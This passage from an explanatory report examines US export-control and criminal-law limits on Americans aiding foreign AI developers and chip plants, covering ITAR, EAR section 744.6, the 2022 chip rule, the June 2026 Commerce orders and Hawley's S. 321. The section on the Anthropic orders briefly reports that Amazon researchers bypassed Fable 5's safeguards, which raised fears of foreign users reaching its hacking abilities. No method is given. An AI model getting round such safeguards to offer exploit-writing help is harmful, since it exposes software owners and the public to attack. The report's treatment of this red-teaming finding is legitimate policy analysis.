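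The payment requirement for intelligence assistance is meant to exclude volunteers, such as hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. State defined payment broadly enough to include gifts, lodging and political favors. But an expert who helped a foreign agency out of conviction and received nothing in return would fall outside the new intelligence entry. State recognized this problem and asked for alternatives, such as covering any assistance the foreign party requested.

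The military entry applies even to unpaid help, but the State Department intended it to cover a higher level of support than front-line fighting. An American who volunteered as an ordinary soldier abroad would not need permission under that entry, though other rules might still apply.

State expected few license applications under the proposal, because it believed that most companies doing this work already needed approval for related services. The law firm ArentFox Schiff questioned whether the new wording on "consulting" might extend State's control to exports of items that currently fall under Commerce's rules.

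The proposal does not appear to have become law by late 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Regulatory Agenda Previews USML Updates, ITAR Changes* (2025) reported that the State Department hoped to update the definition that year, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) found a final rule still on the department's agenda in September. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

### Would training an AI model count?

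The Munitions List has no entry for general-purpose AI models, so an American does not provide a defense service merely by helping a foreign company train one. A military customer does not automatically change this, because under the Code of Federal Regulations, the intended military or civilian use of an article or service does not by itself determine whether the ITAR apply.

The answer can change when someone builds the model into a listed system, as DarkMatter's team did with the exploits it bought. Suppose an American adapts a general-purpose model to sort intercepted radio traffic for a foreign spy agency. The software could fall under the same entry as KARMA, and the American's work would then be a defense service. Under current rules, teaching a foreign army to plan attacks with an AI model could also count as a defense service, as a form of military training.

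| Help from an American abroad | Defense service now? | Under the 2024 proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model for a commercial lab | No | No, unless the lab acts for a foreign government or force and the work supports its intelligence or military activities |
| Adapting a model, for pay, to help a spy agency analyze ordinary documents | Probably not, unless a listed item is involved | Probably yes |
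| Building a model into a listed weapon or intelligence system | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching an army to use a model in combat planning | Probably yes, as military training | Yes |

The hardest case under the proposal would be a national AI lab that works for both civilian ministries and the security services. An American working there might improve a general model that spies later use. The proposed intelligence entry covers assistance that "supports" intelligence activities but does not specify how direct the connection must be or what the American must know about the eventual use. In a criminal case, prosecutors would still have to prove a willful violation.

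To control ordinary frontier AI training, State would therefore need to expand the list. It could add advanced models as defense articles, or the work of training them as a defense service. It has listed widely useful software before, when it treated encryption as a munition.

If State listed the models, the existing definition would cover help with designing, developing, testing or operating them. A, the American who moves to a foreign lab, would need approval even if the lab made only civilian products. B would need approval to give advice by video call. C's published paper would remain uncontrolled, but C could need approval to answer the foreign lab's engineers privately, even if the answers contained only public facts.

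Listing the models would also cause problems inside the United States, because a defense service includes help given to a foreign person there. An American engineer in California might need authorization to work on a listed model with a colleague on a temporary visa. Listing only the service would let State write a narrower entry, such as one limited to help for foreign governments or for labs in certain countries. But State would then have to define which kinds of AI work count as training a frontier model, because no listed article would set the boundary.

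## What happened when the US barred its citizens from helping Chinese chip plants?

In October 2022 the Commerce Department told Americans they needed a license to provide certain kinds of help to advanced chip plants in China. Chipmaking, like AI, is a commercial technology with military uses, and many senior people in China's industry had trained in the United States. The episode is therefore the closest thing to a test of what a rule on AI know-how might do.

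### From weapons programs to chip plants

Commerce wrote the new rule into section 744.6 of the EAR, which already limited Americans' support for foreign weapons programs. In a later proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) traced that control to 1991. Its legal authority is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress also used to extend the control to support for foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) put that extension into effect.

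In the eCFR, "support" for a weapons program includes contracts, services and employment. It also includes shipping the program an item from one foreign country to another, transferring an item to it within a country, and facilitating either of these.

The parts of section 744.6 about shipping apply only to items that are not subject to the EAR, because the ordinary export rules already govern American items, whoever ships them. Suppose a US citizen in Singapore arranges for a German machine tool to go to a missile factory in China. If the tool has no American content, the ordinary rules may not cover the sale, but section 744.6 does, because a US citizen arranged it. A German colleague could arrange the same sale without a license under that section.

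The existing controls depended on Americans knowing what their work would support, but someone who serviced machines at a Chinese chip plant might not know whether the chips would end up in phones or missiles. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this harder to tell and so weakened the controls. BIS then used its power under section 744.6 to inform people that an activity needs a license because it could involve support for a weapons program. BIS can send such a notice to a single company, but this time it published one for every U.S. person.

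From then on, an American could break the rule just by knowing what sort of plant the help was for, without knowing of any link to missiles. In some cases, even knowledge of the plant was unnecessary. The legal theory had not changed. Commerce claimed that plants at this level could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it did not claim a general power over Americans who help a foreign chip industry.

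### Which plants, and which acts

The 2022 rule covered plants in China that made any of these:

- logic chips, such as processors, with non-planar transistors or at a production node (a generation of manufacturing process) of 16/14 nanometers or less
- NAND flash memory, which stores data, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less

U.S. persons needed a license to ship or transfer certain items outside the Export Administration Regulations for use in developing or producing chips, to facilitate such a shipment, or to service the items. Which items were covered depended on what the person knew about the plant. Separate rules covered items subject to the regulations.

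| What the U.S. person knows | Items covered |
|---|---|
| The plant makes chips at one of these levels | Anything for use in developing or producing chips there |
| The plant makes chips, but the person can't tell at what level | Items that match the EAR's listed equipment, materials, software or technology for electronics |
| Nothing about the plant or the purpose | Certain advanced chipmaking equipment, with its software and technology |

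The new provision did not repeat the phrase "any contract, service, or employment", so it arguably did not cover an American who worked on the chips themselves and never dealt with shipments or machines. But it was unclear how far "facilitating" went, and the press described the rule more broadly. Fortune (2022) reported that it barred U.S. persons from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese factories, and that it could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Fortune also called this the first time export controls on China had extended to people, although the 2021 rule had already restricted Americans' help to Chinese military intelligence.

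Officials would refuse licenses by default, except for plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS expected only five extra applications a year for shipments to plants known to be advanced, but 1,600 a year under the new controls on advanced computing chips. The low figure makes sense if officials thought most Americans would stop the work rather than ask permission.

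### Guidance that came after the rule

The restriction on Americans took effect on October 12. On October 28, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) made it much narrower. The restriction then covered Americans who authorized shipments, made deliveries, or serviced the equipment. It did not cover clerical staff who arranged transport or prepared financial documents, or people who only carried out someone else's decision to ship. Most importantly, it left out development and production work that was not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced plants. These exclusions did not protect anyone who knew of a violation.

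BIS also treated each building as a separate plant. An American could help with 28-nanometer chips in one building even if the building next door made 14-nanometer chips, as long as the help stayed in the first building.

ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* said that the guidance on clerical and unrelated work "would have been a nice thing to know" when the rule came out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the chip controls in October 2023 in response to public comments, and the changes took effect that November, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). The regulation now contains the earlier guidance and exempts Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed group of partner countries, unless an owner from China or another arms-embargoed country holds a majority stake.

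As a result, whether an American needs a license depends more on the employer than on the work. Under section 744.6, an American employed by a Japanese toolmaker can service its machines at an advanced Chinese plant without a license, though other export rules may still apply. An American employed by the plant needs a license to do the same job. The exemption covers freelancers when they work for an American or partner-country client, but not when they work for a Chinese one. Commerce began by restricting Americans from helping certain plants and ended up mostly restricting those who work for Chinese companies.

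### Who left and who stayed

The companies acted before the guidance came out. American engineers from the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese plants within days of the ban, according to a Taiwanese report cited by Asia Times. The South China Morning Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US suppliers were pulling their American staff out of Chinese facilities, including those run by Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's top maker of memory chips.

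Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, took its American employees off product development, an order also reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work*. Much of that work would probably have needed no license under guidance BIS published later that month, so Naura may have taken them off it unnecessarily. YMTC asked its American staff to leave, according to the technology site Fudzilla. YMTC's longtime chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down just before Commerce announced the rule. Two people attributed his departure to growing pressure from Washington.

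The Wall Street Journal searched the disclosures and websites of 16 Chinese semiconductor companies and found 43 Americans in senior posts, mostly chief executives, other top officers or vice presidents. Jeong reported the count in *What about US export controls* soon after the rule took effect. It shows how many people at the top of the industry were exposed to the rule, but not how many later left.

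Cao found in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several of the executives had worked in the American chip industry and become US citizens before returning to China. They could legally give up that citizenship, but doing so was personally difficult. Industry executives told Pandaily, a site that covers Chinese technology, that many of those affected had families and assets in the United States.

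People at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai firm whose machines etch circuits into silicon, made different choices. Lilian Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that two naturalized Americans, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, left its board a few months after the rule. Huang left the company entirely, while Du stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee. This roughly fits the guidance, since directors may have to approve sales to advanced plants and technical staff often don't. But both men cited personal reasons, and a deputy general manager might approve sales too. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* attributed resignations at AMEC to the American rules, and said it was unclear whether the company's American staff had been working under licenses.

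AMEC's founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, kept his job and gave up his US citizenship. The company's annual report for 2024 recorded the change, according to Zhang Xinyue's *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington* (2025). Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin, then 82, planned to sell a 0.046 percent stake in AMEC to pay the resulting taxes. According to an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with the article, the annual report for 2022 still listed him as American, so he seems to have led the company as a US citizen for some time after the rule began.

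The first departures came within days, before any prosecution could have served as an example. American companies had licenses and markets to protect, and Chinese companies had reasons to avoid more attention from Washington. The law firm Miller & Chevalier says BIS redoubled its focus on enforcement between the start of 2025 and June 2026. But the people in these accounts complied, changed jobs, or changed nationality, so their cases offer little evidence about what would happen to an American who quietly ignored the rule.

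### The rule on people and the ban on equipment

Commerce announced the rule on people together with a ban on equipment, so their effects are hard to separate. From October 7, a company needed a license to send any item subject to the EAR to a Chinese plant if it knew the item would help make chips at one of the advanced levels. If KLA and Lam Research, both American companies, could not supply parts or software to those plants, their service engineers would have had little to do there, whatever their citizenship. The engineers' departure is therefore weak evidence that the rule on people had its own effect.

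Tokyo Electron is a more informative case because it is Japanese. The equipment ban gave it no obvious reason to withdraw American engineers in particular, so the rule on citizens' assistance is the more likely explanation. But the company could send Japanese engineers instead, so its customers may have lost very little.

The clearest effects were on Americans who worked for Chinese companies. Naura took Americans off product development, and YMTC asked its American staff to resign. The equipment ban required neither step, so both companies were probably responding to the rule on people, or to a broad reading of it.

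It is much less clear that losing these people slowed China's chip industry. According to the digest on Caixin's page, AMEC's revenue in the first half of 2025 rose 43.9 percent from a year earlier, to about 5 billion yuan. Also according to the digest, Yin thought the company had reached "basic autonomy" by the summer of 2024, although Chinese technology still lagged behind foreign standards in quality.

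AMEC's sales are an imperfect measure because they don't show how many advanced chips its machines produced. The equipment ban probably helped AMEC too, by keeping American competitors such as Lam Research away from some of its customers. AMEC's growth therefore does not prove that the rule on people was useless, though it does show that a Chinese company could lose two American directors and still expand quickly, at least when its founder stayed.

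*Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington research center CSIS, also describes China as increasing its investment in advanced chips, and points to gaps in compliance between American and allied companies. US officials evidently don't think the 2022 controls were enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes another round of controls in November 2026, covering remote use of AI chips and the design and manufacture of advanced semiconductors.

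The rule on people probably caused Chinese companies to lose some experienced managers and engineers, and disrupted their work for a while. Any lasting effect on chip output is too small, or too mixed up with the effect of the equipment ban, to see in these figures.

### The attempt to go further

In December 2022, two months after the chip rule, Congress widened the Export Control Reform Act to let Commerce control Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security and intelligence services. The act had previously mentioned only military intelligence.

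In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed using the new power to require Americans to get a license before supporting certain foreign armed forces, military production and intelligence agencies. It published a separate proposal on security services. "Support" would keep its broad meaning, which includes employment, so an American could need a license to work for a foreign arms maker even if the job did not count as a defense service under the ITAR.

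BIS's broad proposal would exclude administrative services, routine shipping and some work for the US government. It would also exclude activities involving published information or fundamental research, an exclusion BIS called longstanding policy. An expert whose advice came entirely from published papers would therefore have a better argument that the advice was exempt under this proposal than under the ITAR.

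Akin Gump's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed* noted that no other country had the same controls or had reported plans to adopt them. A foreign army that lost an American adviser could therefore look for a replacement from another country.

The proposal was not in force in August 2026, when the regulation still contained the older clause on military intelligence. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg had found the proposal on Commerce's agenda as a proposed rule, with the target date moved from July 2024 to August 2025. In November 2026, BIS used section 744.24 for its new rule on data centers. The proposal had set aside that number for intelligence agencies, so BIS has probably not adopted the proposal as written.

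### What carries over to AI researchers

A foreign AI lab that openly employed Americans would probably lose some of them soon after a similar rule took effect. Its senior staff may have families and property in the United States, and its managers have a reason to comply if they want to keep doing business with American companies. A vague rule might drive out more people than the government intended, as seems to have happened at Naura.

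But the chip rule offers little evidence about how a general ban on working for a foreign AI lab would turn out. When Commerce spelled out what Americans could not do in this commercial industry, it restricted authorizing, delivering and servicing particular items, and left most intellectual work unrestricted. A, the American who moves abroad to join an AI lab, would mainly do the sort of development work that the guidance exempted. B's advice by video call would usually be even further from what the rule covers, since B neither delivers nor services anything.

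Chip plants are also unusually easy to regulate. They are large buildings at fixed addresses, and BIS expects Americans to check public information and market data to learn which chips a plant makes. A frontier AI system has no dedicated building. The same team could train a permitted model one month and a forbidden one the next on the same computers. A new employee might not be able to tell which kind the lab planned to train, and a covert project would not appear in market data.

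Chip plants also depend on on-site engineers, many of them from foreign suppliers, to maintain complex machines. When those engineers leave, production can suffer quickly. An AI lab that lost an American researcher would keep its code, computers and whatever the researcher had already taught colleagues, so the loss would mostly affect future work.

The timing of a rule may matter as much as its wording. According to Caixin's digest, Yin founded AMEC in 2004 with 15 engineers from Silicon Valley. By the time Commerce acted, their Chinese colleagues had had eighteen years to learn from them, and the rule did not apply to those who had never become U.S. persons.

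## Which help to a foreign AI developer does US law forbid today?

No US rule bars Americans in general from working for a foreign AI lab. The closest thing to one is the Commerce Department's May 2025 warning, which covers only AI training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Other rules restrict some help indirectly, by controlling the chips a lab uses, the models it can access, or the secrets a new employee might bring.

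### The May 2025 warning

In its policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) applied section 744.6, the rule on support by U.S. persons, to AI training. An American may need a license when all of the following are true:

- The American supports the work, for example under a contract or as an employee.
- The work will or may assist the training of an AI model.
- The training is for a party headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
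- The model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- The American knows about the training, the client and the intended use.

BIS defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using optimization algorithms to judge its outputs and improve its performance. An American who writes training code clearly assists with training, while one who only runs a finished model for customers probably doesn't. It is less clear whether testing finished models counts, because developers use test results to decide how to train the next one.

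Under the statement, where the client is headquartered matters more than where the work is done. An American in Singapore who trains a model for a Beijing company meets the headquarters condition. A French lab training a model for itself does not, so the statement does not cover the lab's American staff. Section 744.6 could still apply to them directly if they knew they were helping a weapons program.

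Most civilian labs fall outside the statement because of how their models are meant to be used. A Chinese company can train a chatbot or a coding assistant with American help, even if it becomes the most capable model in the world. Much government work also falls outside. A model that plans the Chinese army's food deliveries is military but not obviously military intelligence, and the proposal to extend the control to civilian spy agencies has not taken effect.

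Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025), a law firm's reading of the statement, notes that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and that officials may infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. But even that standard is hard to meet with a general-purpose model, because one training run can produce a model for thousands of customers, and the engineers may have no particular reason to think that a military intelligence service will be among them.

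In 2022, BIS dropped the knowledge requirement for help to chip plants, but its 2025 statement did not do so for AI models. The statement describes what the existing rules may already require, so a prosecutor would still have to show what the American knew about the model's purpose.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies have broken no rule. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. A lab that depends on American suppliers might take the threat seriously, but S&P Global (2026) reported in July, citing CSIS, that BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

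### Working on unlawful chips

Other guidance from the same day could apply to Americans at purely civilian labs. It concerns General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids people to use, service or otherwise deal with a controlled item when they know of an export violation connected with it.

BIS believes that Chinese companies probably used American technology, without the required licenses, to design and make most of their advanced chips. Its guidance names three of Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Arnold & Porter, BIS is warning everyone worldwide that using such chips without permission could lead to fines or imprisonment. The only use BIS promised not to punish was testing a chip to find out what it can do.

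An American who takes a job in Shenzhen training an ordinary AI shopping assistant on Ascend chips needs no license under section 744.6, but might break General Prohibition 10 by using the chips. The American might also break it by using Nvidia chips that they knew a smuggler had supplied. A prosecution over Ascend chips would be harder, because BIS says only that violations were likely, and the government would have to prove both a violation and the American's knowledge of it.

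This gives the United States some control over Americans at Chinese labs that train on restricted hardware, but it does not affect Americans at labs that bought their chips lawfully.

### Controls on weights and computing power

The United States has also tried to control AI models as items. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, added a control on model weights. The law firm King & Spalding describes it as a worldwide license requirement for the non-public weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A lab would have needed a license to send those weights abroad, and probably to give a foreign employee access to them in the United States.

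The control would not have applied to a researcher who left with only memories and skill, and BIS never enforced it. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, but left the text in the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. BIS rescinded the framework in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that this also removed the entry for model weights. A lab's weights may still come under the general rules on military intelligence and weapons, which can apply to items that are not on any list.

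The rule that ended the framework also closed a gap in the chip controls. Companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries abroad already needed a license for advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026), but they could rent the same chips in someone else's data center. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

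BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees.

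These duties fall on the people who supply chips or run data centers. An American researcher who trains a Chinese company's model at a Malaysian data center does not need a license merely for logging in, though a manager there may need one. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions a new restriction on U.S. persons.

### The June 2026 orders to Anthropic

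In June 2026 Commerce briefly restricted who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable AI models. Anthropic had just released them when researchers at Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials feared that foreign users could use the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

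Anthropic received Commerce's letter on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the letter's terms. Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer either model, and Commerce counted letting a foreign person use either model as one of these. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

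Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

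Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has often used them to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but this one applied to every foreigner. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review export license applications.

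#### The legal grounds

Commerce relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for using the second power, but found no precedent for applying it to every foreign person regardless of country.

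Both powers also require an export. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. The House passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

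Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible answer that giving a foreign lab access to a model is a slow way of giving it the technology. The lab can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But under the EAR, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This makes Commerce's position look weak, at least for foreign users inside the country.

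Commerce could have relied on a narrower legal basis. Rozenshtein points out that a particular answer about building a cyber weapon might by itself meet the EAR's definition of technology. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

#### How the requirement ended

On June 23 a US customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing mainly that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

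Three days later Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. The requirement still applied to Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the Amazon researchers had bypassed.

Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days. According to Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

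The withdrawal removed the order that Legion wanted the court to cancel, so the court may never decide whether using a model counts as an export. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Commerce could therefore try the same approach again, though its legal basis would still be uncertain.

#### Access and labor

The letters controlled access to two named models, but not people's labor. An American engineer could have resigned from Anthropic on June 13 and joined a lab in Beijing without breaching the order, as long as they did not give their new colleagues access to Fable or Mythos. A Chinese engineer could have stayed at Anthropic and worked on its other systems.

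The order mostly burdened people whom a rule on citizens' assistance would not cover. It shut out foreigners, including those already working in California, but did not restrict Americans who wanted to sell their skills abroad. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the flaw that worries the government.

They could also send know-how abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also describes reports that, before the June letter, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected. A researcher who can no longer use the employer's best model has a reason to go home, and most US controls on skilled help stop applying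 to foreigners once they leave.

Access controls still matter somewhat for know-how, because a strong model can give advice that a lab would otherwise have to hire someone to provide. If a government kept its researchers at home but sold foreign labs unlimited use of such a model, it would lose part of the benefit of keeping them there.

### Secrets, sanctions and investment

Several other laws restrict particular kinds of help. Trade-secret law lets a lab sue a former employee who takes or reveals its confidential methods, but under the main federal statute a judge cannot forbid the employee to take a new job. The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with heavier penalties when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. It would apply to an American who copied a lab's training code for a foreign state, but not to one who offered only general skill in training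 models. Sanctions are broader, because once the Treasury Department blocks a foreign company, Americans generally may not work for it or provide it with services, even if they live abroad and the work is civilian. Harvard Law Review notes that the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", so publishing a paper would probably remain lawful. Outbound-investment rules restrict Americans' investments in certain Chinese AI companies, which affects investors and some founders but rarely salaried employees.

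### The four people under current law

The table applies these rules to the four people described at the start. It assumes that the lab is in China, is not under sanctions, and obtained its chips lawfully.

| Person | Civilian lab | Lab the person knows is training a model for Chinese military intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A, a US citizen who takes a job there | No license for the job | License required, with a presumption of denial |
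| B, a US citizen who advises it from a third country | No license for the advice | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| C, a US citizen who publishes a paper and answers the lab's questions | Paper free; answers usually free | Paper free; private answers may need a license |
| D, a foreign national who trained in the United States and has gone home | No license for the job | No license for the job, but one for passing on technology subject to the EAR |

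A can take the civilian job and use everything A has learned, but must not share controlled technology, such as certain chip designs. A's old employer can also sue over stolen trade secrets. If the lab trains on Ascend chips, A's daily work could breach General Prohibition 10. If the Treasury blocks the lab, A would generally have to resign or get permission to stay.

B is in the same legal position as A, though investigators would find it harder to learn what B knew about the model.

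A private reply from C about a civilian model would need a license only if it contained controlled technology, and most advice about training methods matches nothing on the control list. The military-intelligence case is less clear. C is unpaid and has no contract, but section 744.6 also covers a "service", and months of tailored replies to engineers C knows work for military intelligence look very much like a service.

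US law restricted D more in California, where section 744.6 applied to D, than it does at home. For two weeks in June 2026, an engineer like D at Anthropic also could not lawfully use Mythos 5. After D goes home, American technology is still subject to the EAR, so D may not pass it to a military intelligence service without a license. But D can lawfully join the same lab as A, and even do its military work, as long as D contributes only skill and no technology subject to the EAR.

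## What would a rule written for AI know-how have to say?

To stop A from taking a civilian job at a frontier lab abroad, a law would have to define the forbidden work, list the kinds of help it covers, and say what a person must know to violate it. Two published drafts make these choices very differently. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, or S. 321, which would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese organizations. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published their draft agreement to halt frontier AI. Its Article VIII would forbid the governments that sign it from helping with certain research anywhere. Most of the differences between the drafts arise because the bill targets work with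 a particular country, while the agreement targets a kind of research wherever it is done.

### What S. 321 would forbid

The bill would add a chapter to the federal criminal code. It would bar U.S. persons from intentionally conducting AI research or development inside China, for a Chinese "entity of concern", or in collaboration with one. A second ban covers transferring information about AI research to or from China or such an entity. Both bans extend to anyone who attempts the forbidden act, conspires to commit it, or aids it.

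An organization can be an "entity of concern" without any official naming it. The term covers every university, research lab and company organized under Chinese law, companies with their headquarters in China, and the Chinese government, with China including Hong Kong and Macau. The location of the work is also enough on its own, so an American who did AI research in Beijing for an American company would break the law.

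The definition of AI is broader still. After listing familiar kinds, it adds "any other artificial or automated system, software, or process that uses computation" for tasks such as aiding decisions or collecting data. An American who designed new stock-control software for a supermarket chain in Shanghai would probably be developing AI under the bill.

The bill's definition of U.S. persons covers citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and universities. Unlike section 744.6, it does not cover people merely because they are in the United States, so a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa in California would generally fall outside it. The research ban has no licensing procedure and no exclusion for published work. The bill's trade bans begin 180 days after enactment and its investment ban after a year, but it sets no start date for the research ban, so an American at a Shanghai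 lab might have to stop work the day the president signed the bill.

### The 20-year prison term

Senator Hawley's bill sets different penalties for trade and research. Its ban on importing or exporting AI technology and intellectual property borrows its penalties from the Export Control Reform Act, which, in the copy on GovInfo, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that downloading a Chinese model could bring up to 20 years in jail. The bill's research ban has no prison term but carries a fine of $100 million for companies. TechInformed combined the two sets of penalties, listing the prison term alongside fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

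The penalties for research are still heavy. An individual could be fined up to $1 million, would forfeit any federal license, contract, grant or public benefit, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for a further $1 million and three times its damages. For permanent residents, the bill classes the offense as an aggravated felony under immigration law, which usually makes them deportable.

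A researcher could still risk prison under the bill's export ban. The bill takes its definition of technology from the export-control statute, where the term includes information as well as objects. An American who explained a training method to a Chinese lab might therefore face an export charge. The investment ban can also lead to prison, through the penalties in sanctions law, but it applies to owners and lenders.

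### Objections to the bill

Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that S. 321's definition of AI covers all existing software. Much of their case concerns open-source code, which anyone may use and modify. Engineers at Chinese organizations have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, two libraries that AI developers everywhere rely on, so an American company could break the bill's import ban by updating its tools. An American who posted code publicly could break the export ban when a Chinese company downloaded it. These are strong objections to S. 321's trade bans, but a law about working for particular labs could leave imports and public code alone.

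Their objection to the research ban is harder to answer. By their count, 19 percent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. They infer that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse, but the same joint papers count in both figures, so the gap mostly means that Chinese authors published about twice as many papers. Still, the first figure shows that the ban would affect nearly a fifth of American AI papers, whatever their subject.

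Gupta and Reddie also ask whether a university could be liable for aiding a Chinese student who later goes home. The word "intentionally" gives the university some protection. The case is harder if the student is still finishing a project with a former university in China, because the American supervisor may know that the work is a collaboration with an entity of concern.

The bill's supporters have one good reply, which is that a ban based on the employer's nationality is relatively easy to obey, because a person can find out where an employer has its headquarters much more easily than what it plans to train. But such a ban forbids harmless work in China while permitting dangerous work everywhere else. It would also hinder a joint project that included China, because American scientists could not work with the Chinese government's researchers, even on safety, unless Congress changed the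 law.

### What Article VIII would forbid

The draft agreement restricts research that would "materially advance" toward artificial superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered facilities, or for evading the agreement's limits
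- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal. A technical body sorts the restricted research into controlled work, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited work, which governments must prevent.

In addition to these research rules, the agreement limits training. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires prior approval for those above 10^22. Developers may not give an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training, and a run that needs approval may use only techniques on an approved list.

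Paragraph 4 of Article VIII bars governments from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research, and the examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues explain that they made the list long so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its part.

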